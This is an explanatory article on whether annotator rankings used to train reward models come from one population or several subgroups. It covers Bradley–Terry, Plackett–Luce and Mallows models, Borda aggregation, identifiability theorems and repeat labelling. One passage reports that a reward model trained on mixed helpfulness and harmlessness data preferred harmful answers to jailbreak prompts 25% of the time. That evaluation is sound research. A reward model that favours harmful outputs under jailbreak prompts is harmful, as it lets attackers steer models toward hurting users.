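# Testing whether annotator rankings for reward models come from one population or several

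## How annotators' rankings become one reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Annotators compare several responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which is higher for responses the annotators would probably prefer. Developers then train the language model further to produce responses that score higher.

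A standard reward model gives each response one score, regardless of who is judging it. Developers therefore pool all their annotators' labels and treat disagreement as noise. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this step assumes all annotators share the same underlying preferences and their answers differ only by chance. If that is true, collecting more labels averages out the noise, but if the annotators fall into groups that want different things, it only gives a more precise estimate of a compromise or of the majority's taste. Statisticians have tools, most of them older than language models, for checking which of these two cases a set of rankings resembles.

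### The InstructGPT procedure

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is the best-known early case of training one reward model on many annotators' rankings. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). For each prompt, a contractor rated each of four to nine responses on a scale of 1 to 7, then ranked them from best to worst, with ties allowed. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

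The researchers then broke every ranking into pairs. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. They dropped the ties. Each remaining pair has a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, and the reward model $r$ learns by making this quantity small:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

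Here $x$ is the prompt, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. A pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the winner scores one point above the loser, and 1.31 if the winner scores one point below.

The researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated, they switched to processing each ranking's pairs together. This correlation also matters for any statistical check, because 36 pairs from one person's ranking are far from being 36 independent opinions.

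The formula has no term for the annotator. If two people rank the same responses in opposite orders, their pairs push the scores in opposite directions, and nothing in the finished reward model shows whether one of them made a mistake or they had different preferences. The InstructGPT data rarely included such disagreements because, to save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. Ouyang and colleagues list this as a limitation. They point out that having several contractors label each comparison could show where contractors disagree, and that the average preference may be the wrong target in those cases.

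Where the contractors' work overlapped, they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A single population would produce about this rate if everyone picked the shared favourite of a pair 84% of the time, since $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. Two groups, containing 84% and 16% of the contractors, would produce the same rate if members always picked their own group's favourite and the two groups' favourites always differed.

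In an experiment closer to the question, they split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose data was used in training. The small drop is good evidence that the reward models had not merely learned the quirks of individuals. It is weaker evidence against distinct populations of labellers, because if all five groups contained members of each population, the fifth would look much like the other four.

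Screening probably did not create the agreement among OpenAI's labellers. The company chose its contractors partly for their agreement with the researchers' own rankings, with a soft cutoff at 75%, which could have made the pool look more uniform than the public is. But a separate set of labellers, hired without screening, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

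Early projects asked annotators for different kinds of judgments. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists group rankings, scores followed by rankings, and single choices between two responses, and notes that developers often reduced all of these to pairs of one chosen and one rejected response. Pairs are still the usual format, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes to their simplicity and easy fit with probability models of choice. The main alternative is the rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth points. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where no program can check the answer.

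The source of the pairs has changed more. Developers now commonly sample $N$ responses to a prompt, take the best as the winner, and use either the worst or a random one of the others as the loser. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses this method. The judge can also be a model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a large language model scored every response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, so its scores are not evidence of divisions among people.

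Researchers still collect human rankings, often with an entrance test for annotators. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators made forced choices between two research reports. Before starting, each had to match at least 80% of the researchers' agreed answers on 20 practice pairs. Such a test excludes careless annotators, but it also excludes careful ones who consistently hold a different idea of a good report. When this happens, the remaining pool looks more united than the population it came from.

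### The Borda count and three models of ranking

The checks in the later sections rest on a small set of definitions. All the examples here use three responses, A, B and C.

The Borda count is a voting rule. An item earns one point for each item ranked below it, and the rule orders items by their average points. With $n$ items and $N$ annotators,

$$\text{Borda}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \big(n - \text{position of } i \text{ in ranking } j\big).$$

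In the ranking A, B, C, response A earns 3 − 1 = 2 points, B earns 1 and C earns 0. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) use an equivalent score for language models, which is the chance that a response beats a randomly drawn rival. They report that under ideal conditions, reward learning orders responses exactly by this score.

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, is the usual basis of reward-model training and the source of the loss above. Each response has a score $r$, and only the gap between two scores matters:

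$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

If $e^{r_A} = 3$ and $e^{r_B} = 2$, then A wins with probability 3/5. Adding ten points to every score would not change this probability.

Plackett–Luce extends this to whole rankings. The model builds a ranking in stages, choosing a favourite from all the items, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on. Writing $w$ for $e^r$,

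$$P(A, B, C) = \frac{w_A}{w_A+w_B+w_C}\cdot\frac{w_B}{w_B+w_C}.$$

With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3.

A different approach starts from the distance between rankings. The Kendall distance $d(r, s)$ is the number of item pairs that rankings $r$ and $s$ put in opposite order:

$$d(r,s) = \#\{\,i<j : (r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j) < 0\,\},$$

where $r_i$ is the position of item $i$ in $r$. Between A, B, C and A, C, B the distance is 1, since only B and C have changed places. Between A, B, C and C, B, A it is 3, the largest possible value for three items.

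The Mallows model, from 1957, makes a ranking less likely the farther it lies from a central ranking $\rho$, the consensus. In the notation of Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*,

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{Z_n(\alpha)}\, e^{-\frac{\alpha}{n} d(r,\rho)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how tightly rankings cluster around the consensus and $Z_n(\alpha)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the consensus is A, B, C and $\alpha$ is such that each reversed pair halves the probability. The six orders then have weights 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, which sum to 2.625, so A, B, C has probability 1/2.625 = 38% and its reverse about 5%. The formula accepts other distances too, but most work uses Kendall's because $Z_n$ is then easy to compute.

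### One population or a mixture

A pool of annotators comes from one population, or is homogeneous, when their rankings differ from a single consensus ranking only by noise. A mixture contains two or more subgroups, each with its own distribution of rankings. For two subgroups with shares $\pi$ and $1-\pi$ and distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$, the probability of a ranking $r$ is $\pi P_1(r) + (1-\pi)P_2(r)$.

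Noise here means variation that the same person would show on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small and covers only one kind of task, but it shows how much disagreement a pool of annotators could contain even if they all wanted the same things.

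In the simplest case, all annotators share the same consensus $\rho$ and noise parameter $\alpha$, so it makes no difference which annotator labels which prompt.

Annotators may also share a consensus and differ in how reliably they follow it. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to model this, which multiplies the score gap by a reliability $\beta$ for each annotator:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta(r_A - r_B)\big).$$

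For a gap of one point, an annotator with $\beta = 3$ picks the better response 95% of the time and one with $\beta = 0.2$ only 55% of the time. Annotators share a consensus only if $\beta$ is positive for all of them. An annotator with $\beta = -3$ would pick the worse response 95% of the time, which is hard to attribute to noise.

Unequal noise complicates the definitions, because careful and careless annotators have different distributions of rankings even when they want the same thing. A statistician who fits a mixture may well find two components, although the pool has one consensus. Finding two components is therefore not enough to show that the annotators' preferences conflict.

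With several consensuses, the subgroups really do disagree. Each has its own central ranking, and more careful annotation would not bring those rankings together. Vitelli and colleagues designed their mixture of Mallows models for this situation. It sorts people into clusters and estimates a separate consensus for each. Unequal noise calls for giving some annotators less weight, but with several consensuses a developer has to decide whose preferences the reward model should represent.

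### Two pools with the same summaries

Two invented pools show why we cannot tell from the usual summaries whether rankings come from one population or several. In each pool, 120 annotators rank the same three responses once. The divided pool has two camps with exactly opposite orders. In the noisy pool, the most common order is A, B, C, and the other five orders are equally frequent.

| Order | Divided pool | Noisy pool |
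|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 72 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 16 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 16 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 16 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 16 |
| C, B, A | 48 | 16 |

Each response has the same average Borda score in both pools. In the divided pool, A gets two points from each of 72 people and none from the rest, for an average of 144/120 = 1.2. B gets one point from everybody, for an average of 1.0, and C averages 96/120 = 0.8. In the noisy pool, A comes first 56 times and second 32 times, for an average of (112 + 32)/120 = 1.2. B averages (64 + 56)/120 = 1.0 and C averages (64 + 32)/120 = 0.8.

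The pairwise splits also match. In the divided pool, 72 of 120 annotators put A above B, and the same 72 put B above C and A above C. In the noisy pool, the orders with A above B are A, B, C (40 annotators); A, C, B (16); and C, A, B (16), which also total 72. The other two pairs give the same total, so every pair in both pools splits 60–40. Agreement rates don't distinguish the pools either, since two annotators drawn at random agree on a given pair about 52% of the time in each.

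A reward model trained on the pairs therefore receives identical data from the two pools. A Bradley–Terry fit to either pool gives A, B and C scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. These scores imply that A beats B 57% of the time and beats C 63% of the time, while both figures are 60% in the data, but the error is the same for both pools.

The full rankings do differ, as the positions of each response show.

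| Response | Divided pool: first / second / third | Noisy pool: first / second / third |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72 / 0 / 48 | 56 / 32 / 32 |
| B | 0 / 120 / 0 | 32 / 56 / 32 |
| C | 48 / 0 / 72 | 32 / 32 / 56 |

B is ranked second 120 times in the divided pool and 56 times in the noisy one. The Kendall distance between two randomly drawn annotators, which is the number of pairs they order differently, averages about 1.45 in both pools. In the divided pool it is always 0 or 3, while in the noisy pool it can also be 1 or 2. A developer who splits the rankings into pairs and discards the record of which pairs belonged together can no longer see these differences.

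Even a full ranking from each person cannot show which kind of population produced the noisy pool. The pool could come from 120 equally unreliable people, each with a one-in-three chance of answering A, B, C. It could also come from 24 people who always answer A, B, C and 96 who answer at random, because about 16 of the 96 would also pick that order, for a total of 40. It could even come from six groups, each certain of a different order. Asking the same people again could separate these explanations, because people who were certain would repeat their answers and people who were guessing mostly would not.

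## Theory: what pooling hides and what the labels can reveal

As the two example pools showed, a reward model's scores depend only on the pairs, not on why the annotators disagreed. Under conditions that real training only partly meets, those scores give the same ranking as the Borda count.

### Why pooled pairs produce a Borda ranking

Take a single prompt. A developer forms each pair by drawing two responses independently from one distribution $D$, and a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $P(y \succ z)$. Given unlimited labels, training a Bradley–Terry reward model means minimising

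$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

At the minimum, the loss is flat with respect to every score. Its slope with respect to the score of $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y\succ z)\big],$$

and setting this to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big].$$

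The right-hand side is the average win rate of $y$, which is its Borda count rescaled. The left-hand side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict. Since every response is compared with the same mix of alternatives, the left-hand side depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$ and increases with $r(y)$. A response with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher score.

Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace the identity to Zermelo, who devised the model before Bradley and Terry. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restates the result for language models trained on human feedback.

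In both example pools, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C. Set B's score to 0 and, by symmetry, A's to $t$ and C's to $-t$. The condition for A is then

$$\sigma(t) + \sigma(2t) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2,$$

and $t = 0.27$ solves it to within rounding, since 0.567 + 0.632 = 1.199. B meets its own condition for any $t$, because $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t) = 1$. The calculation uses only the three 60–40 splits, which is why both pools gave the same scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27.

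The proof fails if responses are compared against different alternatives. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and nobody compares A with C. If the two pairs are equally common, B wins 65% of its comparisons and A wins only 60%. But the fitted scores put A above B by 0.41, because A wins most of their direct comparisons. Best-of-N data, described in the previous section, also breaks the condition, because developers choose the winner and loser after judging the whole batch.

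The proof also requires that each response's score can be adjusted independently. A neural network shares its parameters across responses, so raising one score moves others. In the extreme case of a reward that depended only on length, training would match predicted and actual win rates only in an average weighted by length. A good short response could then score badly because most short responses were poor.

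Finally, the best scores have to be finite. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. In the example pools, this would turn each 60–40 split into 100–0, and the loss would keep falling as the scores moved apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite without changing the Borda result. After a majority vote, however, responses are ranked by how many rivals they beat by majority, and the data no longer include the preferences of the 40%.

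### The choice of rivals matters

Even when the theorem applies, the Borda order can depend on how often each competing response appears. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user. One type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. When the third response makes up 2% of the sample and the other two share the rest equally, the second response ranks above the first. Raising the third response's share to 4% reverses that order even though the users' values are the same, and collecting more labels would not remove the effect.

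Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in rewards estimated from Pew Research Center surveys. In 306 of 1,519 questions, a different sampling distribution could change the Borda order of the answers, and in 136 it could change the top answer. Language models add to the problem by producing many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that extra copies change the mix of answers each response is compared with, which can shift the scores of unrelated responses.

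If all annotators share one reward and follow the Bradley–Terry model, the sampling cannot change the order. But a stable order does not prove that they share a reward. In both example pools, A does at least as well as B against every rival, so no choice of rivals could put B first, even though one pool consists of two opposed camps.

### Average reward cannot be recovered from anonymous pairs

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled labels cannot, in general, show even which response is worth most to people on average. The reason is what they call hidden context, which is anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity.

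Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose one unit of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain ten units. The information is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the labels go against it. If the poorer students gained only one unit, the average would be −0.6 but the labels would be the same, so no algorithm could get both cases right from comparisons alone.

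In this example, people always choose what they value more, so the labels don't show how strong their preferences are. Shirali and colleagues show that the impossibility remains when choices are noisy, for any continuous model of choice with at least two types of user, even though under Bradley–Terry people with strong preferences choose more consistently. Suppose 40% of labels favour a response. If everyone picks it 40% of the time, its average advantage over the alternative is −0.41 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If a fifth of annotators pick it 99.9% of the time and the rest pick it 25% of the time, the total is still 40%, but the average advantage is +0.50.

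The Borda count averages each annotator's percentile for a response, meaning how high that person would rank it among all the responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain that this limits the influence of extreme values. That can protect users from a small group with extreme demands, but it also gives little weight to a small group with a serious need.

Pooling can also favour compromises that few people want. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries each have a higher average reward than medium ones (1.33 against 1), but the medium summary wins the Borda count by beating each of the others in just 50.3% of comparisons.

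Suppose each annotator's value for a response equals the average value plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for most ordinary distributions, pooling then does no such harm, because the learned order matches the order of average values. Annotators with the same taste and equal noise meet these conditions, but when two camps disagree about length, the deviations are not independent, because someone who values one long response more than average will probably do the same with the next.

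### A poor fit is not a test for subgroups

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data rather than from a model of annotators. For each pair of responses, the only information about people's preferences in a set of winner–loser labels is the probability that a label favours one response over the other.

The Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these probabilities only if odds multiply along a chain. In the example pools, the odds of A over B are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and so are the odds of B over C. A should then beat C at odds of 2.25, or 69% of the time, but the true rate is 60%. Pukdee and colleagues show that when no set of scores fits, training finds the closest fit in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and gives more weight to pairs that annotators compare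 more often. In the example, this produces the fitted win rates of 57% and 63%.

This misfit does not establish that there are subgroups, because the noisy pool has exactly the same misfit and could have come from 120 identical, unreliable annotators. A perfect fit does not rule out subgroups either. Two equal camps with opposite scores split every pair 50–50, and a Bradley–Terry model with equal scores fits that exactly.

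A good fit can also come from how developers build the pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model fits whenever the winners and losers for a prompt come independently from two sources. A developer could produce such data by taking every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one, without asking anyone to compare the responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden context in anonymous pairs using distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of values for each response instead of one score. The statistic $r^2$ measures how much of the variation in value comes from the responses themselves, so a lower $r^2$ suggests more hidden context. They tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. One version of the method gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 for the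 helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

Mixing the two goals made an ordinary reward model more likely to prefer harmful answers. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred a harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% after training on harmlessness alone.

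The fall in $r^2$ shows that the method can respond to a known mixture. It would still give the same result for the divided pool and the noisy pool, because it uses only the pairs. A low $r^2$ is a reason to collect better labels, but it cannot show whether the annotators want different things.

### Stable disagreement, noise and hidden ties

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what different kinds of labels reveal about a single comparison. They give each annotator a stable tendency $m$. This is the average answer the person would give if asked the same question many times, counting +1 for the first response, −1 for the second and 0 for no preference. Someone who picks the first response 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time has $m = 0.6$. Three quantities then describe the population:

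- The aggregate preference $\mu$ is the average of $m$ over annotators.
- The persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance of $m$ between annotators.
- The hidden ties $\alpha$ are the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it.

Most preference data comes from forced choices, so Saravanan and colleagues assume that an annotator with no preference flips a fair coin. The first response then receives a share $(1+\mu)/2$ of the labels. They prove that anonymous forced choices determine $\mu$ and nothing more about the other two quantities than the limits

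$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

Every combination within these limits is possible. For a 60–40 split, $\mu = 0.2$, so hidden ties could account for anywhere from 0 to 80% of the answers. Without ties, $\tau$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. No test based on the labels can narrow these ranges, because if two explanations produce the same labels, any such test will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

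Repeat labels do determine $\tau$, and the argument is short. Multiply two answers together, so that agreement counts as +1 and disagreement as −1. For two different annotators, the product averages $\mu^2$. For one annotator answering twice, it averages $m^2$, and the mean of $m^2$ over annotators is $\mu^2 + \tau$. Each disagreement lowers a product by 2, so

$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

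where $D_{\text{between}}$ is how often two annotators disagree with each other and $D_{\text{within}}$ is how often one annotator gives two different answers.

Asking the InstructGPT labellers to judge the same comparisons twice would have distinguished between the two explanations given earlier for their 27% disagreement rate. They would have contradicted themselves about as often as they disagreed with each other if they were imperfect judges from a single population, but never if they came from two groups that were each certain of their preferences.

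An even split leaves the most room for interpretation. If 50% of labels favour each response, then $\mu = 0$, and three very different populations could be responsible:

| Population | Two annotators disagree | One annotator gives two different answers | "No preference" answers, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks a side, but at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps, each certain | 50% | 0% | 0% |
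| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeat labels can identify the two camps, but they cannot separate people who waver from people who have no preference. Separating them requires a form with a "no preference" option. In simulations built to match the theory, Saravanan and colleagues found that a rule using only anonymous forced choices did little better than chance at deciding whether to average out disagreement, personalise the model or ask annotators for more detail. The rule became reliable when they added both repeat labels and the "no preference" option.

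The same calculation gives the rate at which annotators would contradict themselves under each of the three possible origins of the noisy pool, whose annotators disagree with one another on 48% of pairs. The rate is 48% if all the annotators are equally unreliable, 40% if 24 are certain and 96 are guessing, and zero if six groups are each certain of a different order.

The case with 96 guessers is a warning about how to read $\tau$. It comes out at 0.16, although nobody in that pool consistently prefers C to A or B to A. The persistent difference lies in how reliable people are. A simple bound helps here. If no annotator leans towards the less popular response, every $m$ lies between 0 and 1, so the average of $m^2$ cannot exceed the average of $m$. It follows that

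$$\tau \le \mu(1-\mu).$$

For a 60–40 split, the limit is 0.16, which corresponds to a gap of 8 percentage points between the two disagreement rates. The mix of certain people and guessers reaches this limit exactly. A larger gap would mean that some annotators persistently favour the minority response, as would any gap for a 50–50 split.

These conclusions assume that people's tendencies stay the same between the two sessions and that the second answer does not depend on the first. $\tau$ will look too large if annotators remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent, and too small if their tastes change between sessions. If some annotators always settle ties by choosing the left response and others by choosing the right, showing the pair again in the same layout will make them look like two groups with different tastes.

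### Why three responses reveal more than two

Even without repeat labels, one answer per person can be enough to find hidden groups if a model links answers to different questions and the question offers more than two responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) applies this result from econometrics to language models.

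In their model, the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as its relevance or style. A vector $\beta$ holds one annotator's weights, so that

$$r(x,y) = \beta^\top \psi(x,y),$$

where $\psi(x,y)$ lists the features of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The aim is to recover how $\beta$ varies across the population when each of infinitely many annotators answers once.

Binary comparisons are not enough. Suppose half the annotators have weights $\beta$ and the other half have $-\beta$. Whatever the difference in reward $t$ between two responses, the share choosing the first is

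$$\tfrac12\sigma(t) + \tfrac12\sigma(-t) = \tfrac12.$$

Every comparison splits evenly whatever the value of $\beta$, so the splits are the same whether annotators are divided over length, divided over humour, or choosing at random.

Suppose each annotator picks a favourite out of three. If half the annotators give A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the other half give them −1, 0 and 1, B will be the favourite of 24% of annotators, and A and C of 38% each. B's share falls to 5% if the rewards are 3, 0 and −3 and their reverse, and it is 33% if nobody has a preference. The pairs split 50–50 in all three cases, but B's share shows how strongly the camps are opposed. The example pools differ in the same way, with B coming first for none of the 120 annotators in the divided pool and for 32 in the noisy pool.

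The theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues restate, which Fox and colleagues proved in 2012, covers far more than two opposed camps. Choices from three or more responses determine the entire distribution of $\beta$, under these conditions:

- Annotators choose with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model extended to several options, and their rewards are linear in the features.
- The distribution of $\beta$ does not have very heavy tails. Normal and uniform distributions qualify.
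- The features vary continuously, over a range that surrounds zero in every direction.
- The responses an annotator sees do not depend on that annotator's $\beta$.

Random assignment of prompts helps satisfy the last condition. The linear form is harder to defend, because a reward model is a neural network and nobody knows in advance which features divide its annotators.

Many binary comparisons from each person would also work. If they are varied enough and reveal the person's choice probabilities, one can solve for that person's $\beta$ directly. But the number of different comparisons must grow with the number of features, which Chidambaram and colleagues consider unrealistic for rich reward models.

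### When pairs can identify two groups

*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that anonymous pairs can identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups, including the groups' shares, if annotators compare at least five items.

Five items is a natural threshold because it is the smallest number for which there are at least as many win rates as unknowns. With $n$ items, each of the two groups has $n-1$ free scores, and the first group's share adds one more unknown, for $2n-1$ in total. The pairs supply $n(n-1)/2$ win rates. Four items therefore give 6 win rates for 7 unknowns, and five give 10 win rates for 9 unknowns. Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to show that the solution is almost always unique, which having enough equations does not guarantee.

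The result holds "almost always" because it concerns generic identifiability, which allows exceptions of measure zero, meaning that parameters drawn at random would hit one with probability zero. Two equal-sized groups with exactly opposite scores are one such exception. Zhang and colleagues give another example, which compares two populations. In the first, half the annotators like both A and B more than everything else, and the other half like both less than everything else. In the second, half put A at the top and B at the bottom, and the other half do the reverse. If the scores are suitably matched, both populations split 50–50 on every pair.

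The larger difference between the two theorems is what they assume about the population. Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of preferences, so a population can contain a balanced pair of opposite groups alongside everyone else. For example, 60% of annotators might share one set of preferences while the other 40% form two equal camps with opposite scores. The camps' combined choices split evenly on every pair, whatever they disagree about, so pairwise comparisons can never reveal what the disagreement is. Zhang and colleagues exclude this population by assuming exactly two groups. Their theorem helps someone who already knows how many groups there are, but a developer checking a pool usually doesn't know this.

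*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) had already given counterexamples with only two groups, which disagree about one response and consider all the others equally good. Suppose that response beats each rival 80% of the time in one half of the population and 40% in the other. Its pooled win rate is 60%, as it would be if the figures were 70% and 50%. Adding more responses does not help, because the pooled win rate against each of them is also 60%.

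Rankings of three responses do not resolve the ambiguity. The three unknowns are the size of the first group and the strength of the special response in each of the two groups. Rankings of three give only two independent frequencies, how often the special response comes first and how often it comes second, whereas rankings of four give three. The theorem of Chidambaram and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that features vary continuously, so that annotators judge an unlimited number of different sets of three instead of a fixed list of items.

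Zhao and Xia also prove that some kinds of data always identify two Plackett–Luce groups, without the exceptions that generic results allow. The table combines their results with those of Zhang and colleagues.

| Label from each annotator | Items needed | Can two groups be recovered? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 5 or more | Almost always | Zhang and colleagues |
| The favourite of three | 4 or more | Almost always | Zhang and colleagues |
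| The top three, in order | 4 or more | Always | Zhao and Xia |
| The top two in order from some annotators, one pair from others | 4 or more | Always | Zhao and Xia |
| A ranking of four | 4 or more | Always | Zhao and Xia |

All of these theorems assume that the researcher knows the exact probabilities, as if from infinite data, and that each group follows its model perfectly. With real samples, a guarantee that holds "almost always" may help little. For example, two exactly opposite camps with shares of 51% and 49% would split every pair somewhere between 50–50 and 51–49, so all the information in the pairs about the camps' preferences would lie within that one percentage point. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes mixtures of this type as notoriously hard to analyse.

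Reward-model data also seldom meets the theorems' requirement that many people judge the same four or five items. InstructGPT's rankings covered enough items, but most sets had only one annotator. Researchers would have to connect different prompts through shared features to draw any conclusion about groups, and that conclusion would depend on choosing the right features.

### Mixtures of full rankings

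Full rankings contain more information than pairs, but they may still not identify the groups if they cover too few items. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) showed in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that a mixture of $k$ Plackett–Luce groups is not always identifiable with $2k-1$ items or fewer. Two groups therefore need at least four items, and three groups need at least six. With only three responses, as in the example pools, different two-group mixtures can sometimes produce the same ranking frequencies.

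More groups can be identified if one accepts measure-zero exceptions. Zhao and Xia cite a result from the same 2016 work that full rankings of $m$ items generically identify up to $\lfloor (m-2)/2 \rfloor!$ groups, which is 3! = 6 for eight items.

For Mallows models, the main result also requires a full ranking from each person. Liu and Moitra (2018), in *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models*, proved that the components are identifiable for any fixed number of groups. The proof requires each group to make up a minimum share of the population and every two groups to differ by a minimum total variation distance. This distance is the largest gap between the two groups' probabilities for any set of rankings. Under these conditions, a large enough sample will include rankings from every group and rankings that help tell any two groups apart.

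Two Mallows groups can meet these conditions even if they share a central order and differ only in how carefully they rank. A researcher looking for a conflict between the groups therefore still has to compare their central orders.

### Every verdict assumes something about a single group

All these results on mixtures assume that each group's rankings follow a particular kind of distribution. Without such an assumption, one ranking per annotator can never prove that a pool is a mixture, because every annotator could be drawing from a single distribution that matches the pool's frequencies.

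In the divided pool, this would mean that each of the 120 annotators answers A, B, C with probability 60% and C, B, A with probability 40%. This could happen if the instructions ask for the more helpful response and annotators decide anew each time whether "helpful" means thorough or brief. A pool of such annotators would have no camps, but its rankings would look exactly like those of a pool with two camps.

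We can therefore call the divided pool a mixture only if we assume that a single group could not have such a distribution. Under the Mallows model it could not, because an order that swaps two neighbours in the central ranking A, B, C must be more common than the complete reverse. Nobody in the pool answered A, C, B or B, A, C, yet 48 people answered C, B, A. The Plackett–Luce model also rules out a single group. B beats C in 60% of comparisons, so B should have the larger weight and come first more often than C, but C comes first 48 times and B never does.

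The noisy pool is more ambiguous. A single Mallows group centred on A, B, C should produce A, C, B more often than C, B, A, but both occur 16 times. A statistician who assumed a Mallows model might therefore look for a second group, but a single group fits perfectly if it makes random errors, with all wrong orders equally likely.

Collecting several rankings from each annotator reduces this dependence on shape. If all annotators draw their answers independently from the same distributions, a person's answer to one prompt doesn't help predict their answer to another. So if the people who chose the longer response on one prompt are more likely than others to do so on another, they must differ from the rest in some lasting way. This holds whether the noise follows the Mallows model, Plackett–Luce or neither.

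Shirali and colleagues show that two labels per person are enough to estimate, to a first approximation, how much the reward gap between two responses varies across users. Their method trains a model on pairs of labels from the same person. They also prove that the usual kinds of estimator cannot recover this variance from anonymous labels, however many there are.

Even then, developers have to assign prompts at random, or differences between prompts could be mistaken for differences between people. Fatigue and changes in the instructions can also correlate one person's answers within a session. A lasting difference between annotators does not show whether they form distinct groups or a continuous range of tastes, or how many groups there are. Answering those questions still takes a model, and Zhang and colleagues point out that many methods for separating groups need several comparisons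 known to come from the same person or group. A developer who deletes the annotator identifiers loses this evidence, even if every annotator labelled hundreds of prompts.

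## Significance tests for agreement and for differences between groups

The theorems on identifiability assume unlimited data. With 120 annotators, a statistician also needs significance tests to judge whether chance alone could have produced a pattern. The best-known tests for rankings, Kendall's coefficient of concordance and the Friedman test, do not check whether a pool has one consensus, though they are easily mistaken for tests that do.

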